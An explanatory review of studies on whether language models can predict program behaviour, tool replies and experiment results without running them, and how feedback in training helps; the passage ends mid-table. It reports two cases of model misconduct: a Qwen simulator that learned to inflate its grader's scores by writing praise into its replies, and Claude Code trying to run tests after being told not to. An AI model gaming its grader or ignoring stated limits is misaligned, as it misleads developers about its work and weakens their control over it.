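Many scientists post a manuscript online as a preprint before a journal publishes it. Researchers can then compare the text before and after feedback, which they usually can't do for code and laboratory work. Klein and colleagues did this in *Comparing published scientific journal articles to their pre-print versions* for thousands of papers from two preprint servers, one mainly for physics and mathematics and the other for biology. They scored how similar the titles, abstracts and main texts were and found that papers generally changed very little.

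A similarity score can miss the most important change. If a referee persuades the authors to replace "causes" with "is associated with" in a 5,000-word paper, the claim becomes much weaker but the score barely moves. A text predictor's total loss on the paper also hardly changes, because nearly all of the loss comes from words the referee left alone.

In 2020, Carneiro and colleagues compared biomedical preprints with the journal versions of the same papers, using a checklist of details such as how the researchers chose their sample. The journal versions reported about 5 percentage points more of the items. This improvement was consistent but small, and it concerned how authors described their studies more than what they found.

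*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts, figures and tables of preprints with those of the versions journals had published by the end of April 2020. The number of figure panels and tables changed little. The conclusions in the abstract changed noticeably in 17.2% of papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of papers on other subjects, though most of these changes didn't alter the paper's overall message. Learning whether a paper's conclusions had changed would therefore give about 0.7 bits of information for a COVID-19 paper and 0.4 bits for any other, not counting what the new conclusions said.

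Refereeing seems to take a lot of effort for how little text it changes. An author may spend weeks on replies and extra analyses that add only one table and two sentences to the paper. Still, a predictor may need more bits to encode an unexpected number in that table than to encode all the verbs the author softened for reviewers. Counting tables wouldn't reveal the addition if the author removed another table to make room.

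These comparisons probably understate the influence of referees. They include only papers that a journal accepted, so they omit manuscripts that authors abandoned after rejection. Some authors post a preprint after revising it for one journal. The COVID-19 papers in Brierley and colleagues' sample went from preprint to publication within a few months, perhaps with less scrutiny than usual. Experienced authors also add the limitations paragraph and the obvious comparison before anyone asks, so the first public version already reflects referees' demands on earlier papers.

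## Can a model predict what a program will do without running it?

Programmers often run their code to find out something the code already determines, so in principle a model could work out the answer instead of guessing. Researchers test this by showing a model a program and asking for the hidden result.

### Stating what a function returns

The best-known test of this kind is CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024. It uses 800 short Python functions. In one task, the model gets a function and an input and has to state exactly what the function returns. In the other, it gets the function and an output and has to find an input that would produce that output.

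One such function takes two numbers, a and b. It sets y to a, adds y × i to y for each i from 0 to b − 1 in turn, and returns y. With a = 1 and b = 3, y starts at 1, stays at 1 when i is 0, becomes 2 when i is 1, and becomes 6 when i is 2. A person would write down y at each step, but a model that answers at once has to finish the arithmetic inside the network before it writes the 6.

### Training on the run itself

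In September 2025, Meta's research group FAIR released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Its report, *CWM* (2025), argues that a model trained on code only as text learns what code looks like but not what it does when it runs. FAIR therefore also trained the model on execution traces, which record a program's run line by line, including the values of its variables.

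FAIR collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs for them (partly at random and partly by asking another language model), and recorded the runs of more than 120 million functions. In the training text, the source code comes first. Then each step gives the function's variables just before a line runs, followed by the line itself. An ellipsis stands for any value that hasn't changed since the previous step. For the function above, a simplified trace looks like this:

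| Line about to run | Values that are new or changed |
|---|---|
| y = a | a = 1, b = 3 |
| for i in range(b) | y = 1 |
| y += y * i | i = 0 |
| for i in range(b) | none |
| y += y * i | i = 1 |
| for i in range(b) | y = 2 |
| y += y * i | i = 2 |
| for i in range(b) | y = 6 |
| return y | none |

A finished program omits all of this. In a trace, each result appears right after the code that produced it, so the training loss directly rewards the model for working out what each line does.

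FAIR also traced correct and incorrect solutions to programming contests, and the tests of more than 21,000 software projects. A second model rewrote 75 million of the function traces as step-by-step English descriptions, and FAIR discarded any description whose final result didn't match the real one. The traces record only a function's own variables, not global variables or effects outside the program, such as a change to a file.

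The other new material was 3 million records of agents at work on code from 3,150 projects. In 45% of the records, FAIR had deliberately broken a working function, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement, and the agent had to repair it. The rest started from real bug reports. FAIR kept both failed and successful attempts, and trained the model to predict the computer's replies as well as the agent's commands. FAIR first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion, 30% of which were traces, agent records and similar material.

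### Answering at once and stepping through

FAIR tested the model on CRUXEval in four ways. The table gives the share of outputs the model predicted correctly, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

| How the model answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| States the output directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Jumps straight to the return value in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Writes the full trace first | 87.3% | 87.7% |
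| Reasons in ordinary language first | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The first two rows are closest to predicting finished text, because a model doing that can't write out intermediate steps first. Getting 58% to 68% right is far better than chance, since an output can be almost any value. Writing out the steps reduces the final model's errors from about a third of the questions to 12% with a trace and 6% with ordinary reasoning. The trace is also shorter, averaging 497 tokens compared with 1,164 for reasoning. *CWM* also reports a score of 83.4% for the final model with its reasoning mode off, so the score for direct answers depends a good deal on how the test is set up.

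The second row suggests that the model hadn't learned to run a trace without writing it out. It did worse when it had to skip to the end of a trace than when it was given the question in its ordinary form. When it wrote traces in full, 96.9% of the recorded states were exactly right. The model seems to have learned a rule for executing one line, and it relies on the written trace to keep track of where the program is.

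High scores could also come from recognition. Many short functions are variations on code that appears thousands of times in training data, so a model could often predict the right output from what such functions usually return. An interpreter, the program that runs Python code, handles strange programs as easily as familiar ones. If a model is simulating execution, it should stay accurate on long runs, odd programs and unusual rules.

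Some questions about programs can't be settled by simulation. For example, running a program for any length of time can't prove that it will never stop. FAIR built a test from 230 small programs, half of which stop. To get credit for saying that a program doesn't stop, a model also had to name an input on which the program was still running after five seconds. Always answering "stops" would score 50%. Code World Model scored 37% when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, also scored 94% with reasoning, so training on FAIR's traces wasn't necessary to reach that score.

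### Long runs and text values

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines how FAIR's model fails when it writes full traces. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model got 85.0% of CRUXEval right. On 723 cases from HumanEval, another set of short Python functions, it got 91.4% right, gave a wrong answer in 4.5% and ran out of tokens in 4.1%. A trace grows with the number of lines the computer executes, so a three-line loop can fill thousands of tokens.

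Strings, which are values made of text, accounted for 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the errors. To find out why, Rahmani generated programs that apply several simple functions one after another, with no loops or branches. The model made no mistakes on 70 programs that applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other kinds of data. For strings, Rahmani kept only functions that the model handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 75% with two functions in a row, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five. If errors had occurred independently at the single-function rate, accuracy with five would have been 79%.

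Rahmani's explanation is that the model doesn't see individual characters. The separator "-." is one token by itself, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens. When the model has to split the text at "-.", it looks for a token that isn't there. The explanation fits the examples, though a full test would need a similar model that reads one character at a time.

These results count against the idea that the model only recognizes familiar programs, because people don't normally write programs that chain five random operations, and the model still got all 70 of the non-string ones right. They also show that the model doesn't simulate Python exactly, since the way it splits a string depends on how the characters are divided into tokens, while Python's rule doesn't.

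Rahmani tested long runs with programs of 8 to 128 lines in which every line shuffles the values of five variables. The models had to give the final values. Accuracy collapsed for FAIR's model beyond 64 lines, and it also fell for GPT-5 as the programs grew. FAIR's model usually went wrong by writing down a line that wasn't next in the program. It then updated the variables correctly for that line, which made every later state wrong.

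When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 lines. If errors are equally likely at every step, that is about one error in 1,200 steps. The model is therefore very reliable at single steps, and long runs fail because it loses its place in the program, even though the whole program is in its input. An interpreter can't lose its place, because it keeps an exact record of which line comes next.

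### When familiar symbols change their meaning

An interpreter applies all the rules of its language, even odd ones. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models do the same. An exit code reports whether a program ended in success or an error. Each prompt contained a program and the full rules of a small language similar to C. The model had to say whether the program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke.

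Marinov and colleagues started with 491 working programs and broke each in five ways. They put a "break" command outside any loop, put a "continue" command outside any loop, divided by zero, took a remainder after division by zero, or used an undeclared variable. Random answers would be right about 17% of the time. In one variation, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so + meant subtraction and * meant division. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the strongest model overall, which reasons before it answers. The prompts stated the rules in two notations, and the table covers one of them.

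| Programs | Median length | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Translated by a language model | 106 lines | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Randomly generated | 786 lines | 89% | 58% | 68% |

On short programs, the model learned new symbols from the rules almost perfectly, but it had trouble with old symbols that had a new meaning. Much of this loss may come from missing a single kind of program error. Each of the five kinds appears in a sixth of the programs, so a model that missed every division by zero, now written with a multiplication sign, would lose 17 points. Marinov and colleagues found that models spotted fewer divisions by zero after the symbols were exchanged. Across all the models, the median loss was 32 points with unfamiliar symbols and 19 with exchanged ones. The weaker models apparently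 relied more on recognising ordinary code than on the rules they had just read.

The strong models' most common mistake was to say that a broken program would run, which is the worst kind of error for someone using a model to anticipate failures. On the short programs with the usual symbols, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was right 70% of the time when it answered directly and 99% when it reasoned first, a pattern similar to the one on CRUXEval.

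The test requires less simulation than it appears to. A model can spot a "break" outside a loop without following the run, but not a division by a variable that holds zero. Longer programs are harder to follow, and they also make it harder to find one bad line among hundreds. All the models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

### Judging a fix without running its tests

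In real software, what a line does may depend on code in a dozen other files. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested whether a model could tell if two patches, or code edits, meant to fix the same bug would pass and fail the same tests. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, and the correct answers came from running the tests.

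For the main comparison, Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches by an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct, and compared each with the fix the project had accepted. They used two of Anthropic's models as judges.

| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, seeing the problem and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, also seeing the edited files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
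| Browse the whole project as an agent | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Browse, and fill in a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The agent could read the project's code and tests but not run them. It could run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves. For the structured argument, the agent had to state what each patch changed, follow each test through both patches and, if it thought the patches differed, name a test that would show the difference. This approach took about twice as many steps as browsing freely.

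A simple program that measures how similar the two patches look was right 73% of the time, using the threshold that worked best on these same patches. So part of the score for a single call can be reached without understanding the code. Half of the patches were correct, so running the tests would give one bit of information about each. If a judge is equally likely to be wrong about correct and incorrect patches, it gives 0.63 of that bit when it is right 93% of the time and 0.42 when it is right 86% of the time, while the similarity measure gives 0.16.

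In one example from Django, a tool for building websites, two patches were meant to print years before 1000 with two digits. One formats the year with a function called "format" and keeps the last two digits, and the other takes the remainder after dividing by 100. For the year 476, both seem to give 76, and without the structured argument the agent declared the patches equivalent. But the file being edited defines its own "format" function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. The agent discovered this when it had to trace the call and searched for the definition. As models did with exchanged symbols, it had assumed that a familiar name had its usual meaning, this time in widely used code.

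Most of the errors that remained with Opus 4.5 and the structured argument occurred because the agent assumed what a function did without following its code, or guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its function names when it couldn't read the source. On a harder set of 170 pairs, chosen to include similar-looking patches with different results, the structure raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. When the task was to locate the faulty lines behind 90 bugs in Java programs, the share of bugs that Opus found within five guesses rose from 43.3% to 47.8% with the structure, but Sonnet's fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. Ugare and Chandra also warn that the models may have seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, which would raise all the patch scores.

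### Simulating a tool's reply

Real tools for agents to train on, such as databases and booking systems, are expensive to build, so some developers have a language model write the tools' replies instead. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such replies are, using 400 cases from 167 small environments. The model received the current stored data, the agent's command and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. Its predictions were then compared with the real tool's results.

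Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their reasoning modes off.

| Changes the command makes to the data | Cases | Share with all the data right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because a model that always answered "nothing changes" would match them. It would also be right on 25% of all 400 cases, while the seven models were right on 32.5% to 42.3%. Ordinary compounding of errors could explain much of the drop in scores as the number of changes grows, because a case counts as right only if every change is right. A model that predicted each change correctly half the time, independently of the others, would get only 3% of the cases with five changes right, and all seven models scored 4% or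 less on those cases. Liu and colleagues instead call the drop a "state-change cliff", a threshold at about five changes beyond which models collapse. Some models recovered slightly on the largest changes because those cases often repeat the same edit many times.

The models sometimes left out the side effects of a command, and when a command made more than four changes, many of them reported none. Other errors were unavoidable. Some tools store the time they ran, which can't be determined from the code or data, so even a model that simulated the program perfectly would have to guess it.

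Four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where at least three changes were needed and the data was wrong. A tool's reply is often a stock sentence confirming a transfer or booking, which a model can write without working out how the transfer changed the accounts. An agent trained on such replies would have no sign that the data was wrong.

Reasoning before answering might help, as it did on CRUXEval. But when Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples, adding worked-out steps lowered its overall score from 35.0% to 30.3%. A better mixture of examples raised the score to 45.3%, higher than that of any of the seven larger models, but the model still got almost nothing right when a command made five or more changes.

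Alibaba's Qwen team built larger models for this job, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team trained them on more than 10 million records of agents using seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps. The model reads the history and the next action, reasons at length and writes the environment's reply. Unlike the models in EnvSimBench, it usually has to infer the current state from the history. The team reports that it outperforms leading general models on the team's own benchmark, where another language model grades each reply against the real one for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

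High grades of this kind are easier to get than exact matches. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to raise its grades by writing praise into its replies, such as a statement that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that checked for exact correctness. Factuality improved most during training but remained the lowest of the five grades, as one would expect if the facts in search results and databases often can't be worked out from the history.

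### How much this helps with finished code

FAIR also measured whether training on traces helps a model predict code that people have finished, rather than answer questions about what a program does. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued with one trillion more in four different mixtures. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the row above. The pull requests are changes that programmers proposed to projects on GitHub.

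| Data added | CRUXEval outputs right | Loss on accepted fixes | Loss on agents' records | SWE-bench bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Execution traces | 73.9% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Records of agents at work | 74.5% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

The execution traces raised the model's accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, and at finding inputs from 45.8% to 51.5%. But its loss on fixes that programmers had accepted fell only from 0.55 to 0.54. Other people's finished changes lowered that loss nine times as much as the traces did.

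This doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the traces that helps it predict finished code, because a check supplies only a few bits per program. If the loss is in nats, as usual, a drop of 0.01 per token over a 200-token fix comes to 2.9 bits. A compiler or test suite would supply that much if it rejected 86% of an author's drafts. A loss rounded to two decimal places is therefore too coarse to show whether the model learned everything it could from such a check, or nothing.

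If the model had learned to foresee failures, we would expect its own code to work more often, even after such a small drop in loss. The share of bugs it fixed didn't rise. But with 500 bugs, chance could shift that share by a point or two, and the model could run its code while fixing them, so it had little need to predict the results.

Training on records of agents at work, unlike training on traces, lowered the loss on other such records by about a quarter and raised the share of bugs fixed from 18.4% to 22.1%. The computer's replies in those records may explain the gain, though some of it may come simply from learning the format.

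Much of this feedback text is also easy to predict. FAIR left half of the computer's replies out of the training loss because they varied so little. The Qwen team sorted replies by how much they added to the command before them, and kept only 5% of the replies that mostly repeated the command. For example, a message that a file now exists adds almost no information when it comes straight after a command to create that file.

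## Experiments that withhold feedback or put it back

To measure how much feedback helps, researchers have to give it to some models, withhold it from others and compare the results. Some vary whether a model can run its code while it writes. Others vary the training text, keeping failed attempts or a computer's responses in one model's text and removing them from another's.

### Sixteen models and a C compiler

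Kjellberg and colleagues measured how often 16 models' C programs compiled on the first attempt, then gave the same models a compiler and measured again. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. The 699 tasks came from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same small problems in many programming languages. When a program failed to compile, software sent it back to the model with the error messages and asked for a fix, for up to five rounds.

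Every model's compile rate rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. The best unaided model, Llama 3.3 70B, went from 92.0% to 99.9%, leaving one task unsolved. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. By the third, all but the two smallest models had reached at least 92% of their final number of compiling programs.

Kjellberg and colleagues didn't run the programs against tests, so the compile rates don't show whether the programs worked. They checked by hand what each model wrote for three tasks, such as listing the files in a folder. Of these 48 programs, 12 were correct without the compiler and 16 with it. The number judged incorrect fell from 26 to 14, so most of the improvement was in programs that became partly correct.

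The unaided models also had only one attempt, as Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the compiler's messages from that of the extra tries. If a model's programs compile with probability a on every task, at least one of five fresh attempts will compile with probability 1 − (1 − a)⁵. Some tasks are harder than others, which lowers this probability on average, so the formula gives a rough upper limit on what blind retrying could be expected to achieve.

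| Model | One attempt | Up to five rounds with the compiler | Limit for five blind attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 135M | 2.9% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Of the 16 models, only Qwen 3 4B did better than this limit. For the others, the experiment can't rule out that trying again without the messages would have worked as well. But the messages probably helped, because most models made small repairs instead of starting over. Phi-4, for example, changed about four lines between its first and second attempts.

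Qwen 3 4B's gain of 79.4 points may have little to do with C. Many of its first replies probably weren't programs, and the request for a fix probably corrected the format. That request told the model to put its code in a marked block, which the original prompt didn't mention. The model's second attempts had almost no text in common with its first, and about 340 lines changed on average. When Kjellberg and colleagues looked at the replies least like the reference solutions, most contained only prose.

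Errors fell more when the compiler's messages identified the fault clearly. Syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references, such as calls to functions that don't exist, by 87%. For these, the compiler names the faulty line or the missing function. Errors from writing in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%, and a C compiler's messages about a Python program are confusing. These percentages come from the tasks on which the compiler loop helped most, so they overstate the typical effect.

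### Agents that may not run the project

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied stronger systems on harder work. They first analysed 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs from SWE-bench. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per bug, from 2 to almost 19 depending on the agent and model. About 58% of the runs passed, and runs late in a session passed more often than early ones.

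Lin and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on 200 bugs, the first 100 from each of two SWE-bench subsets, Lite and Verified. Three agents tried to fix each bug under each of five rules, 3,000 attempts in all. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Under the strictest rule, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the software the project needed wasn't installed. The agent could still read and edit all the code. The other rules gave it a budget of one or three test runs, asked it to keep the cost of running code in mind, or set no limit.

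Each figure in the table is the share of 100 bugs that the agent fixed, according to SWE-bench's own tests.

| Agent and bugs | Running banned | Budget of one | Budget of three | Asked to mind the cost | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
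| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

The ban on running code lowered the two commercial agents' success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. It also cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its working time by about half. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 pairs of attempts ended the same way with or without the ban. In 29 of the other pairs, the agent succeeded only when it could run code, and in 24 it succeeded only when it couldn't.

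Running code may still help, even though the difference wasn't significant. Lin and colleagues tested whether each of the six pairs of results was equivalent to within five points, and only Codex on Verified passed. Pooling the 400 pairs for the commercial agents gives a rough 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.2 when agents could run code. A gain of four points would matter to a company that fixes thousands of bugs.

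Despite being told not to, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug, and about half of those attempts produced a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified bugs with software blocking the test commands. Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything. With the block in place, it could still use a basic Python interpreter for small calculations.

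The budgets hardly limited test runs. With one run allowed, OpenCode still tried to run tests 12.9 times per Lite bug, compared with 10.7 times with no limit. It scored best under the one-run budget, but fewer runs can't be the reason. It also submitted a fix more often under that budget, for 74 of the Lite bugs compared with 50 when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues think that long test output filled its model's small context window. If so, it isn't clear why the one-run budget helped, since it didn't reduce the number of runs.

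The bugs and their accepted fixes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and an agent that remembers a fix doesn't need to test it. Lin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the fixes each agent wrote with and without the ban. The two fixes were identical for 24% of bugs with Claude Code, 14% with OpenCode and 1% with Codex, which makes word-for-word recitation unlikely as the main explanation. A model could still remember which file to change and roughly how, then write the details afresh. OpenCode's model finished training before Verified was released, but the benchmark was built from fixes already public on GitHub, so the model may still have seen them.

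The tasks were also short. Of the 100 Verified bugs, 62 had an accepted fix that changed the code in only one place, and Claude Code took about 20 minutes per bug even without restrictions. Running code might matter more for larger changes, but there is little data on this. Of the 13 bugs whose fixes changed four or more places, Claude Code fixed six under the ban and three without it. Lin and colleagues also suggest that running code may be more useful for speeding up a slow program or finding security flaws.

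### Why the agents' own tests helped so little

Agents chose which tests to run after editing the code, but SWE-bench judged the result with tests they hadn't seen. When Claude Code ran its own checks on bugs it failed to fix with or without the ban, at least one run passed in 81% of cases. For Codex, the figure was 100%. This is a weak standard, since one successful run of an unrelated test would meet it. The percentages are also approximate, because the tables in Lin and colleagues' paper give inconsistent counts of these failures.

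A better comparison is between bugs the agent fixed and bugs it didn't. After the first edit, 49% of Claude Code's runs passed on bugs it fixed under both rules, and 41% passed on bugs it failed to fix under both. For Codex, the figures were 52% and 56%. If a fix were equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong, the result of one Claude Code run would provide only about 0.005 bits of information about which it was. A failed run can still lead to a repair, but the agents' tests evidently didn't target their mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a bug report will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the test.

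Running code before editing didn't help much either. Claude Code often tried to reproduce a bug to find its source, but about half of these runs gave no useful clue. When the commercial agents fixed a bug, they had found the right file more than 95% of the time, with or without the ban. In more than half of their attempts, they made only one edit.

All this explains much of the difference between the two studies. In Kjellberg and colleagues' study, the compiler both gave the feedback and determined whether the program succeeded, so a model could keep trying until it met the standard. The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment couldn't run the official tests at all. If Kjellberg and colleagues had scored the programs with hidden tests, the gains would probably have been much smaller, as the hand check suggests.

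Weak models also have more to learn from a compiler than strong ones, because a check supplies log₂(1/a) bits when a share a of drafts pass it, and fewer of the weak models' drafts pass. Strong models can work out many test results for themselves, so they gain little from running those tests. In Ugare and Chandra's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 could tell 93% of the time whether a fix would pass a project's tests without running them.

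The results from banned agents therefore suggest that for many ordinary bugs, the code contains most of the information a test run would have given. This gives some support to the idea that a model could predict finished fixes by inference. But even under the ban, Claude Code used about 65,000 tokens per bug, many of them to read files and reason. A model that predicts the same fix from a finished file has only one forward pass per token and can't open other files.

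### Simulated biology experiments

Reading substitutes less well for an experiment than for a test run. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciGym, a test in which language models can run simulated experiments. It uses 350 published mathematical models of biological systems, such as the reactions that carry a signal through a cell. A computer can use each model to calculate how the concentrations of the system's substances change over time.

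Duan and colleagues deleted the reactions from each system and replaced the names of the substances with random four-character codes, so that a language model couldn't recognise a famous pathway. The model had to work out the missing reactions. It had up to 20 rounds, in which it could write Python code or request an experiment. Each experiment changed the starting concentration of a substance and returned the concentrations of all the substances over time.

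If adding more of substance A makes more of B appear while A runs down, the model can conclude that A turns into B. But if an enzyme C speeds up the reaction without being used up, the model may learn nothing from C's concentration. To discover C's role, the model has to rerun the experiment with more or less C and compare how fast B appears.

Duan and colleagues tested six models on the 137 systems with fewer than ten reactions. All six recovered more reactions and predicted concentrations more accurately than they did without experiments or tools. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only 32% of the reactions, and 38% of those it proposed were right. When it also had to identify the substances that speed up or slow down each reaction, the figures fell to 17% and 21%. Errors in the predicted concentrations grew with the number of reactions. They also grew when Duan and colleagues changed the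 starting concentrations, which suggests that the models had partly fitted their own data instead of finding the mechanism.

The models that couldn't run experiments also couldn't run Python, so some of the improvement may come from being able to calculate. The simulated laboratory is also much easier to work in than a real one, since its readings contain no noise and cover every substance. Even so, being able to run experiments wasn't enough, because the models often didn't choose the ones that would have settled the matter. The versions tested date from October 2024 to April 2025, and newer models may choose their experiments better.

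SciGym is much harder for a text predictor than a bug in a Python project, because the codes remove nearly everything a reader could use to guess the missing reactions from general knowledge. A real paper includes the names of the substances, so a model whose training covered the pathway could predict much of the result without an experiment.

### Training on searches and mistakes

The other way to test the value of feedback is to keep it in the training text. Two experiments in 2024 did something close to this with small models and artificial problems. Their training text included wrong turns and corrections, which a careful author could have found alone. The experiments therefore tested the effect of including the process behind finished text more than the effect of including outside feedback.

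*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 31, one solution is 8 × 3 = 24, 24 + 5 = 29 and 29 + 2 = 31. A record of the search might start with a failed attempt, such as 8 × 5 = 40, 40 − 3 = 37 and 37 − 2 = 35, before going back to try something else.

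Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 problems. They trained one model of 250 million parameters on the shortest correct solutions, and an identical model on records of 12 simple search programs working on the same problems. Only about 57% of the records reached a solution, so the second model was trained on 285,000 correct answers and the first on 500,000. The model trained on search records still solved 51.27% of new problems, while the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%.

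The two models had equal numbers of training steps, so the difference comes from the kind of text. The model trained on searches also writes a search when it answers, and Gandhi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right solution appeared anywhere in it. The other model produced only one line of calculation. Part of the gain therefore comes from having several tries rather than from what the model learned. The compiler experiment also allowed several tries, but here the model had to detect failed attempts without outside feedback.

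After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search models solved 36% of the problems that the search programs had failed to solve. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), also used the clean solutions, giving them to a model one step at a time as subgoals while it generated its own searches. Training on the resulting records raised the model's score on Countdown. Reinforcement learning then raised it further, but did not do so after ordinary training on examples. The drawback is that the records take up many more tokens than the solutions, and computation grows with the square of the length.

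Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave their model equal numbers of tokens of text with and without mistakes. They note that people who spot an error while writing an article delete it, so models rarely see an error followed by its correction. The experiment used computer-generated school mathematics problems in which some quantities depend on others. A typical mistake is starting to calculate the number of desks in a school before working out the number of classrooms. In the altered training text, half of the steps in a solution could begin with such a mistake, followed by a marker withdrawing it and then the correct step.

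Ye and colleagues trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations and tested on longer ones. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and 94% after training on the version with mistakes. Both training sets had the same number of tokens, so the more accurate model had seen fewer problems.

The model rarely made mistakes, even though it was trained on text that contained many of them. When a fifth of the steps in its training text contained a mistake, it withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. This is because the model gave the correct continuation at each step more probability than any particular mistake, and Ye and colleagues generated the answers with software that favoured the likeliest text. If they had sampled strictly in proportion to the model's probabilities, a well-calibrated model would have made mistakes about as often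 as they appeared in its training text.

Ye and colleagues also found that detecting a mistake is easier than correcting it. They took a model trained only on correct solutions and added a small classifier that read its internal activity. The classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, and it recognised the problem in about 60% of the model's own mistakes. But when they used it to make the model retry a step, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Further training on corrections didn't teach such a model to fix its mistakes when it adjusted only a small part of the network. Full retraining on as much new text did, but that amounted to starting again.

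This result counts against the idea that a model can reconstruct the missing process from finished text alone, at least in this simplified setting. The model seems to have learned from error-free solutions to recognize a wrong step but not to recover from one. But the problems contain only one kind of mistake, and a program inserted it and its correction with perfect accuracy. Mistakes in real programs are more varied, and correcting them often depends on a message from a compiler or a test.

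### Predicting what the terminal will reply

Agents' records contain the computer's replies to their commands, but developers who use reinforcement learning usually train the model only on its own commands and leave the replies out of the loss. In *ECHO*, a Microsoft Research project, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including the replies in the loss.

In the experiments, an agent types commands into a terminal to complete a task, such as processing a data file, and automatic tests check at the end whether it succeeded. GRPO, a common training method, runs the agent several times on the same task and makes the commands from successful runs more likely. If every run fails, the agent learns nothing from them. With the smaller starting model, often fewer than 15% of the runs succeeded, although every run contained error messages and file listings that showed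 what the commands had done.

ECHO adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_GRPO + λ × L_Env

L_Env is the ordinary log loss on the terminal's replies, averaged over their length. Its weight is λ, which Shrivastava and colleagues set to 0.05. Adding the term requires no extra runs and almost no extra computation, because the model has already processed the replies to generate its next command.

This comparison is cleaner than the compiler experiment because both versions of the agent see the same kind of replies while they work and receive the same rewards, but only one is trained to predict the replies. The table shows the share of successful attempts, first on 100 unseen tasks like those in training and then on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public test of 89 tasks.

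| Starting model | Similar tasks, rewards only | Similar tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, rewards only | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

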